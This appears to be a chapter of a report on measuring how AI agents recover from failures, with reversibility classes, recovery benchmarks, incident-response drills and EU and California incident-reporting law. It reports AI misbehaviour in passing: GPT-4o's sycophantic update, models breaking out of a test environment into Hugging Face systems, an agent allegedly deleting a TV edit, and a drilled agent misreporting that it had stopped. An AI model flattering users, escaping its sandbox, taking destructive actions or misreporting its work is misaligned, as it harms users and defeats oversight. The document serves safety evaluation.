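Published recovery times are hard to compare because researchers measure them from different starting points. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) measures from when a tool fails to when the agent resumes correct work. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) also includes the time it takes to notice that a group of agents has gone off course. Other papers count only from when recovery begins. For the pricing agent described earlier, recovery took 4 hours from the first wrong price but 3 hours 35 minutes from the alarm.

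An average recovery time can also leave out failures that never end. The tool-routing paper estimates that an agent with pre-written fallbacks recovers from an expected fault in about 10 milliseconds. When several tools fail in a combination nobody planned for, the same agent silently drops steps and never recovers. The mean over successful recoveries would still be about 10 milliseconds, so an evaluator should also report the share of failures that ended within the time limit.

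### Five classes of action

An operator can judge the reversibility of many actions before the agent takes them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, with examples from tools for databases and for Git, which stores successive versions of files.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Read a database record | Act |
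| R1 Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Save a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2 Compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the list of changes waiting to go into Git | Ask every time |
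| R4 Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Send private data to an outsider | Never act alone |

Exact restoration has three conditions:

- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever must undo the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of changes may meet the first condition but not the other two. The class also depends on a call's arguments, because the same database tool can read one record or overwrite thousands. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class, and any call the software doesn't recognize counts as R4. Saving a copy of the current state can move some actions from R4 to R1, provided the software confirms that the copy exists before the action runs.

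Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers and rated 333 as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 (57%) as irreversible and 31 as exactly restorable.

These labels are drafts, and a review suggests that many are too optimistic. Sufi rated 148 tools, matching the draft label on 75 and giving a more severe rating to 67 of the other 73. The sample contained all 31 tools with an R1 label, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review was not independent. Some of the disagreement arises because it is unclear whether a routine notification to other people counts as an effect. Still, evaluators should be most suspicious of claims that an action is exactly restorable, and should test them.

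### When undoing erases later work

The file experiments show what such a test should look for. An agent edited a text file, and in some cases a colleague edited it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Merge the saved file with later edits |
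|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person; work kept | Agent's edit removed; work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person; work kept | Left for a person; work kept |

Restoring the saved file brought back the original bytes every time. This method would therefore get a perfect score on a test that compared the file only with its starting state, even though it destroyed the colleague's work in eight cases.

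Databases and Git had the same problem. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added, and the database looked exactly as it had at the start. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest version removed a colleague's newer version from the history and left the agent's in place. Even with no colleague involved, undoing a version made during an unfinished merge lost the markers Git uses to record that a merge is under way.

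Whether an action is reversible can also depend on software that the agent doesn't control. After an agent closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. These were a few local tests on selected cases, so they can disprove a general claim that an action is reversible but can't show how often recovery fails in use.

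### Checking the application and the steps

Agents can often repair a problem themselves if a tool fails partway through a task. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026; a different Gupta wrote *ReliabilityBench*) tested this on GitLab, a real application for managing software projects. The agent had to read files, look through existing issues, create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The experiment injected short rate limits, server errors, a false verification result and a loss of permission.

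After each run, a program inspected the project itself to check that it contained exactly one correct issue and a correct report, and that the older files and issues were intact. Full success also required the agent to have read the files, looked at the existing issues, verified the result and returned a short reply in the right format.

Of the 1,879 runs with a known outcome, 318 left the project in the correct state but failed the full requirements. In all 318, the agent gave no valid reply, and in 311 it also skipped required reads. An agent could reach the correct state without those reads because the instructions supplied the text of the issue and report for it to copy. In real work, an agent that skips the source files would get the right result only if nothing in them mattered. Even so, a badly formatted reply is much less serious than a damaged project, and an evaluator should report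 the two separately.

### Recovery advice

The main experiment compared two messages that an agent might receive when it tried to finish too early. One listed the unfinished steps and explained how to handle them, while the other only invited the agent to take another turn. Each model had 216 planned pairs of runs.

| Model | Advice won | Advice lost | Change in full success | Range allowing for missing runs |
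|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 20 | −8.33 points | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 8 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

Only the result for GPT-4o mini is clear, and it is based on nine similar tasks. In all 20 losses, the agent had hit a rate limit of one or five seconds. It read the advice, called no more tools and reported that the task was incomplete. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have encouraged it to give up, although the experiment can't isolate that sentence's effect. The reports were honest, but the block would have cleared within seconds.

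These are old models, but in a separate experiment the newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice in 17 pairs and better in none. All 17 losses occurred during bursts of server errors. A revised policy that also told the agent which operations had actually run worked better. On new tasks, it raised GPT-4o mini's correct final states from 142 to at least 161 of 192. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had little to gain because they already completed every recoverable case with a known result.

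A simple automatic retry may help agents recover as well as written instructions do. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents fully succeeded in 21 of 48 runs with rate limits. Adding one automatic retry raised this to 46, as did giving the model another turn. An evaluator who tests recovery instructions should therefore compare them with a plain retry, a neutral message, and no help.

### When the reply never arrives

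Retrying is dangerous when the action may already have happened. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200 and gets no reply, so it can't tell whether the charge went through. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice, but if it assumes the charge succeeded, the shop may get nothing.

The usual protection is to make the request idempotent, meaning that sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. The agent's software attaches a key to the request, and the service ignores any later request with the same key.

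Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, found that idempotency prevents duplicate actions but gives the agent no information about what happened. The study replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of an agent's software while injecting crashes and other faults. The full system logged each action, attached idempotency keys, and checked the target application after a crash to find out what had happened (reconciliation). It repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117.

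Xu then switched off reconciliation but kept the keys. There were still no duplicates, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it could do so every time. Removing the log and the functions that depend on it lowered successful recoveries from 300 to 200 out of 300.

Once recovery began, it took a median of 1.09 seconds on the Windows machine and 0.28 seconds on the Linux machine, and 95% of recoveries took no more than 2.13 and 0.56 seconds respectively. The full system was slower than the simplest one, handling about a seventh as many operations per second. It also did not mark an action as finished without stored evidence, so when Xu made the storage of evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Xu ran the tests on single machines with a small test database, and many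 trials reused the same 24 cases. The results show how the mechanisms differ, but the exact rates probably wouldn't hold in a live service.

### UndoBench

An agent that can't do a task normally has little chance of finishing it after a fault. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, remove this effect by running each task twice, once normally and once with a fault:

conditional recovery = tasks completed both with and without the fault / tasks completed without the fault

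In the main experiment, a service carried out the agent's action but its reply never arrived. Two small Llama models completed 2,406 of 2,880 tasks (83.5%) without this fault. They completed 1,124 of those 2,406 when the fault occurred, a conditional recovery rate of 46.7%. When the software simply retried, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect.

Newer models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered on 21.1% of the tasks it could normally do, and GLM-5.2 on 21.9%. Both figures are imprecise because the test has only 12 workflows; the interval for Gemini runs from about 3% to 44%.

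The timing of the fault made a large difference. The next table covers both newer models on the four workflows where the researchers could interrupt a change partway through.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

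If a workflow fails before changing anything, retrying is safe and a more elaborate method adds nothing. When workflows failed partway through, only checking first helped, and the 26% comes entirely from one cloud workflow in which the agent could see which part already existed. In another workflow, a leftover lock file stopped Git from working, and knowing about it would not have helped an agent without permission to remove it.

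Keys made little difference because most of the services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 workflows honour keys, conditional recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. The low scores therefore reflect the services and the retry software more than the models. An evaluator who finds a low recovery rate should check what each service supports before blaming the agent.

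Keys can also cause separate requests to be treated as duplicates. UndoBench calculates each key from the task, the tool and the arguments of the call. Two identical calls in one task get the same key, so a customer who wanted two identical gift cards might receive only one. The opposite problem can arise when software returns an agent to a saved checkpoint. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. The software needs its own record of completed outside actions that survives the return to the checkpoint.

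### Rolling back the agent itself

Sometimes the fault lies in a new version of the agent. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) examines how well an operator can undo a bad change. The study was done at Uniphore, a software company whose platform automatically rewrites its agents' instructions after failures.

Wang and Qi's main measure is restoration fidelity, the share of test tasks with the same outcome after the undo as before the change. It will rarely be 100%, because agents behave differently from run to run. To measure this variation, they ran the unchanged agent twice and got the same outcome on 95% of 20 airline tasks. An undo can't be expected to score higher than this noise floor.

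Putting back a saved copy of the old instructions gave exactly 95%. This was expected, since the restored text was identical, but it confirms that the measure works. The researchers then had a model write an undo without seeing the old instructions, as an operator without a saved copy might have to do. On a different set of tasks, with a noise floor of 98%, its three attempts scored 75%, 83% and 90%. None of them brought back the old behaviour, but the three rewrites were similar, so this is a small test.

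Even a perfect undo doesn't reverse what the agent did while a change was in place. Each of three approved changes altered the outcome of 24% to 28% of 50 tasks, while 8% of outcomes differed between two runs of the unchanged agent. On average, the changes exceeded that noise floor by 17 percentage points. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went from failure to success, so the average success rate barely moved. An operator who watched only that average would have missed the customers who got a worse result. Recording which version handled each task lets the operator find those customers and review their cases.

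The study tested only changes to instructions. A company that trains its own model can keep the old weights, but one that rents a model can't return to a version the provider has withdrawn. Agents with long-term memory are even harder to roll back, because the restored version may read false notes left by the faulty one. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. They also warn that rolling back can itself do damage, for instance by repeating a payment or restoring a revoked permission.

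### A season of television

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere because the finished edit had been deleted. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent that the production company had given access to its server. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the sources put the loss at many hundreds of days of work.

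TV4 disputes that AI was to blame. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found a person had made the mistake, and that its programme director blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the launch moved to 2027.

The backup matters regardless of who deleted the files. The production had one, so an auditor who asked only whether a backup existed would have found nothing wrong. None of the accounts mention whether anyone had ever tried to restore an edit from it. Trying would have either given evidence that recovery was possible or revealed the problem while the edit still existed.

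### A recovery test

An evaluator can test recovery on a copy of the system in eight steps:

1. List every action that changes something and give it a reversibility class. For each one rated restorable, write down where the earlier state is and who can put it back.
2. Set limits for recovery time and lost work, and define what has to be correct afterwards, including permissions and half-finished tasks.
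3. Run each task normally, to find the ones the agent can do.
4. Repeat those tasks with a fault before the change, partway through it, and after it but before the reply.
5. Have another user make legitimate changes between the failure and the recovery.
6. Recover with only the people, credentials and copies that would be available in a real incident. Restore at least one full-sized backup to an empty system.
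7. Inspect the application, its history and the outside services. Look for mistakes that remain, later work that has vanished, and actions that happened twice.
8. Put a changed version of the agent into service, restore the old one and compare outcomes with two runs of the unchanged agent.

The report should then give these numbers, separately for each class of action and each fault point where they apply:

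| Number | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Exact restoration | Tests in which the mistake is gone and all later work survives / all tests |
| Compensation | Tests that ended in an acceptable substitute / all tests, with the average cost |
| Irreversible effects | Tests with harm that nobody could undo or make up for / all tests, with severity grades |
| Unknown outcomes | Tests in which nobody could establish what had happened / all tests |
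| Duplicate effects | Faulted runs in which an action happened twice / all faulted runs |
| Conditional recovery | Tasks completed both with and without the fault / tasks completed without it |
| Recovery time | Median and slowest time, from the failure and from detection, and the share of tests within the limit |
| Lost work | Hours and records missing after recovery, including later work that the recovery erased |
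| Version rollback | Restoration fidelity and the share of outcomes the change altered, each beside its noise floor |

Recovery-time figures should count tests in which the system never recovered as failures to meet the time limit. Suppose a system recovers in two minutes in 60 of 100 tests and never recovers in the other 40. The median recovery time for the successful tests is two minutes, but the system would miss any time limit in 40% of the tests.

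Even after 30 successful restores in a row, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% by the rule of three. If all 30 restored the same small file, they are even weaker evidence that the operator could recover the whole database.

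## Running incident-response drills

An incident-response drill tests people as well as software, because a backup is of little use if nobody with permission to restore it can be reached. The organization stages a failure while observers record who notices, who takes charge and how long each step takes.

### Three kinds of drill

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined incident. In a functional drill, they carry out parts of the response with their real tools and phone lists, but on a copy of the system. In a live drill, they act on the system that customers use.

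| Kind | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Two managers each think the other one decides | Whether anyone would notice the problem, or how long any step takes |
| Functional | An expired password, a missing permission, a slow script | Whether the same steps work at full scale |
| Live | Whether the response works on the real system, and how fast | How people behave when customers are actually being hurt |

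A discussion is a sensible first drill, since it takes an afternoon and doesn't disturb customers. But a report should always name the kind of drill, because "We can roll back the model in ten minutes" is weak evidence if someone only said so in a discussion.

### Five response times

Observers should time five steps separately.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | First harmful effect | A person or an alarm identifies a possible problem |
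| Declaration | Detection | Someone with authority declares an incident |
| Access restriction | Declaration | The harmful function no longer works for anyone |
| Rollback | Declaration | The last user and the last internal team are back on the earlier version |
| Notification | Declaration | The people affected receive an accurate account |

The time to stop is the time taken to declare the incident plus the time taken to restrict access. The last three steps can overlap, so adding up all five would count some hours twice. If a law sets a deadline for notification, the observers should also time that step from when the legal deadline starts running.

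### What each hour costs

If a failure causes harm at a steady rate, the total harm can be estimated by multiplying that rate by the time until the failure stops. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, and an update makes one output in a million harmful. That is 1,000 harmful outputs a day. If the developer takes 36 hours to detect the problem and 6 more to roll the model back, the failure lasts 42 hours and users receive 1,000 × 42 / 24 = 1,750 harmful outputs.

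The delay before detection accounts for 1,500 of the harmful outputs, but restricting the system quickly after detection also helps. If the developer blocks 90% of the harmful outputs one hour after detection, the total falls to about 1,560, even though the rollback still takes six hours.

Releasing the update to 1% of users first may help less than it seems to. Suppose the developer relies on complaints, users report 1% of harmful outputs, and no one investigates until there are 15 reports. An investigation would then start after about 1,500 harmful outputs, however many users have the update. The small release would only spread those outputs over 150 days, compared with a day and a half for a full release. With a monitor that flags half of harmful outputs, 15 alerts would take about 30 harmful outputs, or three days of the small release.

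### Two real responses

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

A few months later, two bugs lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, gives the dates of both bugs.

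| | OpenAI's update | Anthropic's first bug | Anthropic's second bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault began | 24 April | 5 August | 26 August |
| Company recognized a problem | By 27 April | Early September at the latest | Early September at the latest |
| First restriction | Late on 27 April | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rollback or fix complete | 29 April | 4 September | 5 September |
| Public account | 29 April | 9 September | 9 September |
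| Fault to repair | About 5 days | 30 days | 10 days |

OpenAI first restricted the model by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The company began the rollback the next day and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on 29 April. Timing the rollback only until free users had the old version would have made it look faster. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's statement to late on the night of 29 April.

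OpenAI's detection time depends on what counts as detection. Some of its expert testers said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores looked good and the users who tried it liked it. If the testers' unease counts, OpenAI detected the problem before any ordinary user encountered it, and was slow to act rather than slow to detect.

Anthropic's first bug affected a small percentage of requests to one model and got worse from 29 August. The company opened an investigation in the week before its 9 September notice, so the bug probably went unrecognized for over three weeks while it was small. On 9 September Anthropic said that this bug and a second one were resolved. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected another model. A drill should therefore test whether the team finds everything the fault affected, as well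 as whether it repairs the part it found first.

Users helped reveal the problem both times. Neither company had chosen the date, so these timelines are better evidence than most drills could provide, although each company wrote its own account.

### A drill for a model developer

Suppose a developer wants to know how it would handle an update that makes its system recommend a dangerous combination of medicines about once in a million requests. To start the drill, a controller slips 20 invented transcripts among the real ones that the monitoring team and its software examine, without warning the team. Phoning the team to announce an incident would leave detection untested, and slow detection caused most of the harm in the exposure example.

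The response team needs an incident commander who can restrict the model without asking anyone, a deputy with the same power, an engineer, someone to assess the harm and someone to write to users. Companies do not always make clear who has this authority. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. The observers and the controller, who can end the drill if it threatens the real service, are separate from the team.

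After detection, the controller makes things harder. Two of these events come from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Time after detection | Injected event | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The commander doesn't answer | Whether the deputy knows they may act |
| 20 minutes | Figures arrive showing that users like the update | Whether the team declares an incident anyway |
| 2 hours | The previous version turns out to have a security flaw | Whether another safe version is ready |
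| 3 hours | A model without the update gives similar advice | Whether the team looks for a second cause |

Timing starts when the first invented transcript arrives. The developer might allow 12 hours to detect the problem, 30 minutes to declare an incident, another hour to restrict access, and six hours from the declaration to complete the rollback. At the rates in the exposure example, a team that only just met those limits would let through about 770 harmful outputs if the restriction blocked none of them.

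The developer can run the rollback live without exposing anyone to a bad model by switching all its traffic between two versions it has already approved. To pass, the team must meet every limit, server records must show that no user or internal team is still on the withdrawn version, and the team's draft notice must name the right models and dates.

### A drill for a company running agents

A shop with a refund agent can run a functional drill on a copy of its system, with invented customers and a test payment account. At 02:00 on a Saturday, the controller makes the agent start paying refunds twice, which produces one wrong $50 payment a minute.

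The duty manager has the authority to cut the agent off. An engineer revokes its credentials, someone from finance traces the payments, and someone from customer service prepares the messages. In a small firm one person may do several of these jobs, but the engineer who stops the agent shouldn't also certify that it has stopped.

Soon after the engineer stops the agent, it reports that it is no longer paying refunds, but a background process continues to pay them. The manager then learns that the shop's checkout uses the same credential, so revoking it would stop all sales. The model's supplier takes two hours to reply. Until then, the shop can only restore its own earlier instructions and permissions, or have staff do the work by hand.

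The clock starts at the first double payment. If the shop allows 30 minutes for detection and 10 more to declare the incident and stop the payments, its limits accept a loss of $2,000. The pass conditions are:

- The payment service's own records show no wrong payment after the limit.
- Every revoked credential fails when someone tries it.
- The list of customers to notify matches the controller's list exactly.
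- Staff can handle the waiting claims by hand.

A drill is especially useful for the third condition. The controller planted the errors and knows exactly which customers they reached, whereas in a real incident nobody may ever be sure. The shop could add a live part to the drill by taking the real agent out of service for an hour and having staff handle its claims.

### The written review

Both organizations should write a review within about a week, while people still remember why they hesitated. It should list the five measured times, with the log entry behind each, and explain every missed limit. Each repair needs an owner and a date, and the team should then repeat the part of the drill that failed.

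Someone outside the response team should write the assessment of a drill. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that sort incidents at generative AI services into four severity levels and ask providers to assess their own responses afterwards. A company can learn from assessing itself, but it has an obvious reason to judge its own response leniently.

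The log entries matter because a statement that someone took action is weak evidence that they did. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used 9,705 entries from AI incident databases to classify how organizations and others responded. They warn that a reported response may be only an announced commitment, and that their data can't show whether it reduced the harm.

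### Exercises and commitments so far

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first exercise on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. MeriTalk reports that it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists two such exercises. Both were discussions, which could improve cooperation between agencies and companies but couldn't measure how fast any company can withdraw a model.

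*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), examines a more extreme emergency, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. It finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommends that developers write escalation protocols and train with them regularly. Without a threshold, a drill can't measure declaration time fairly, because nobody can say when the team should have declared an emergency.

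Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists for *AI Security Priorities*, who ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. The same work was not among their ten most important priorities, so they may favor it more for its low cost than for its importance.

Developers' written commitments are often too vague to base a drill on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who makes the final decision. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident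 scenarios". This commitment doesn't by itself require anyone to practise the procedures.

The Future of Life Institute has asked developers directly. Its 2026 survey lists five elements of an emergency response:

- a global rollback within 12 hours, which the company has tested in the past year
- a similarly tested ability to restrict a model's functions
- at least one full live drill or simulation in the past year
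- a written plan with a trigger threshold, a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies

Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 index returned the survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Answer on emergency response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | "Other", with links to its policies |
| OpenAI | C | "Other", with a description of its plans and controls |
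| Google DeepMind | C | None published |
| Meta | D+ | None published |
| Z.ai | D- | All five elements |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had already reported a live drill in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The company's D- grade doesn't reflect its drills, because the question about them is not one of the index's graded indicators. Z.ai's answer is hard to evaluate because it gives no date, scenario or response times, and the institute can't verify what companies tell it. The wording "drill/simulation" could also describe an exercise that never touched the real system.

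OpenAI's answer describes escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. It doesn't mention any drills, but cites the GPT-4o withdrawal as proof that OpenAI's rollback works. The withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI can roll back a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but weaker evidence that it can do so quickly, since the rollback took about 24 hours, twice the survey's limit. OpenAI might have gone faster if the outputs had been more dangerous, which a drill could test.

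### How much a pass proves

One successful drill is very weak evidence of how often the team would succeed. If a team passes n drills in a row, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is the nth root of 0.05, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

| Passes in a row | Success rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 59 | 95% |

A company that held one drill a year would need 59 years without a failure to show a success rate of 95%, and a single failure would raise the requirement to 93 drills. During that time, it would replace the model, the software and the staff many times.

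Small parts of an incident response are easier to drill repeatedly than the whole. An engineer can script 59 credential revocations in an afternoon, and a manager can page the person on call every week. But if a response has five independent steps that each work 95% of the time, the whole response works only about 77% of the time.

Drills are much better at finding defects than at estimating success rates. If the rollback script lacks a permission and fails every time, a single drill will reveal it. If a defect makes half of all attempts fail, five drills have a 97% chance of revealing it at least once. A company that has passed every drill should therefore probably make the next one harder.

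Announcing the date of a drill makes it easier in ways that are hard to see afterwards. People stay near their phones, and someone checks the rollback script the day before. Drills held only during a 40-hour work week also leave more than three quarters of the week untested. OpenAI, for example, recognized its problem on a Sunday and changed the system prompt late that night. A controller can announce a three-month window and pick the hour at random, sharing the chosen time only with the people needed to keep the real service safe.

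A team that writes its own drill scenarios will tend to pick failures that its tools can detect and that it can fix by rolling back to an earlier version without the fault. An outsider could instead draw scenarios from past incidents and keep them secret until the drill starts.

Real incidents avoid both problems, so a company should record the same five time measurements for every incident, including minor ones. A dozen small incidents a year would serve as twelve unannounced tests. The records would still make detection look better than it is, because they omit incidents that nobody noticed.

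## What laws and standards already require

AI laws mostly require a safe design or a written plan before release, and a report after serious harm, so a company that times its drills usually does so by choice. Rules for industrial control systems and financial firms go further and require a tested result.

### Design duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its main design rules to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, scores credit or works as a safety component in a regulated product. A shop's refund agent or a programmer's coding agent would normally fall outside that category.

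Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fail-safe plan is optional. The instructions for use must state the system's levels of accuracy and robustness, but Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of each, without setting a figure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

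Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. It sets no limit on how long stopping may take.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers change agents so often that many agents would probably lose the exemption quickly.

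Most providers will assess their own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor before release. But the regulation gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, strong powers over many systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The office can order access to such a system, appoint independent auditors and make the company keep its data.

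### Reporting serious incidents

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. Providers who also built the underlying model will usually report to the AI Office instead. A serious incident is one that leads to any of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
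- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The general deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. Providers can file an incomplete report first, which is sensible because they may not know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. Railway, for example, needed two days to recover the PocketOS data.

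After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, the provider must tell the authorities first. A team that rolls back a faulty agent should therefore save the faulty version first.

The duty to file such a report probably has no practical effect before December 2027, although Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The new dates cover only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed sections, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties due for delay.

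### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

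The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how providers can comply with the Act. Signing it is optional, and providers can show compliance in other ways. Signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing it. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadlines for reporting incidents as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Other deadlines run up to 15 days. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

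In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of two models internally, they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One of the two models was unreleased, and the Act's duties mostly concern models on the EU market.

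*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had recently occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

### California and New York

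In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has also required it since 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. These larger developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

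Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
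- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last kind does not require actual harm, and it excludes deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

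Under this definition, the theft of a model's weights would not be a reportable incident if nobody was hurt. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is broader. This difference may help explain why *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face breach as an example of a gap in reporting rules, while Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable in Europe.

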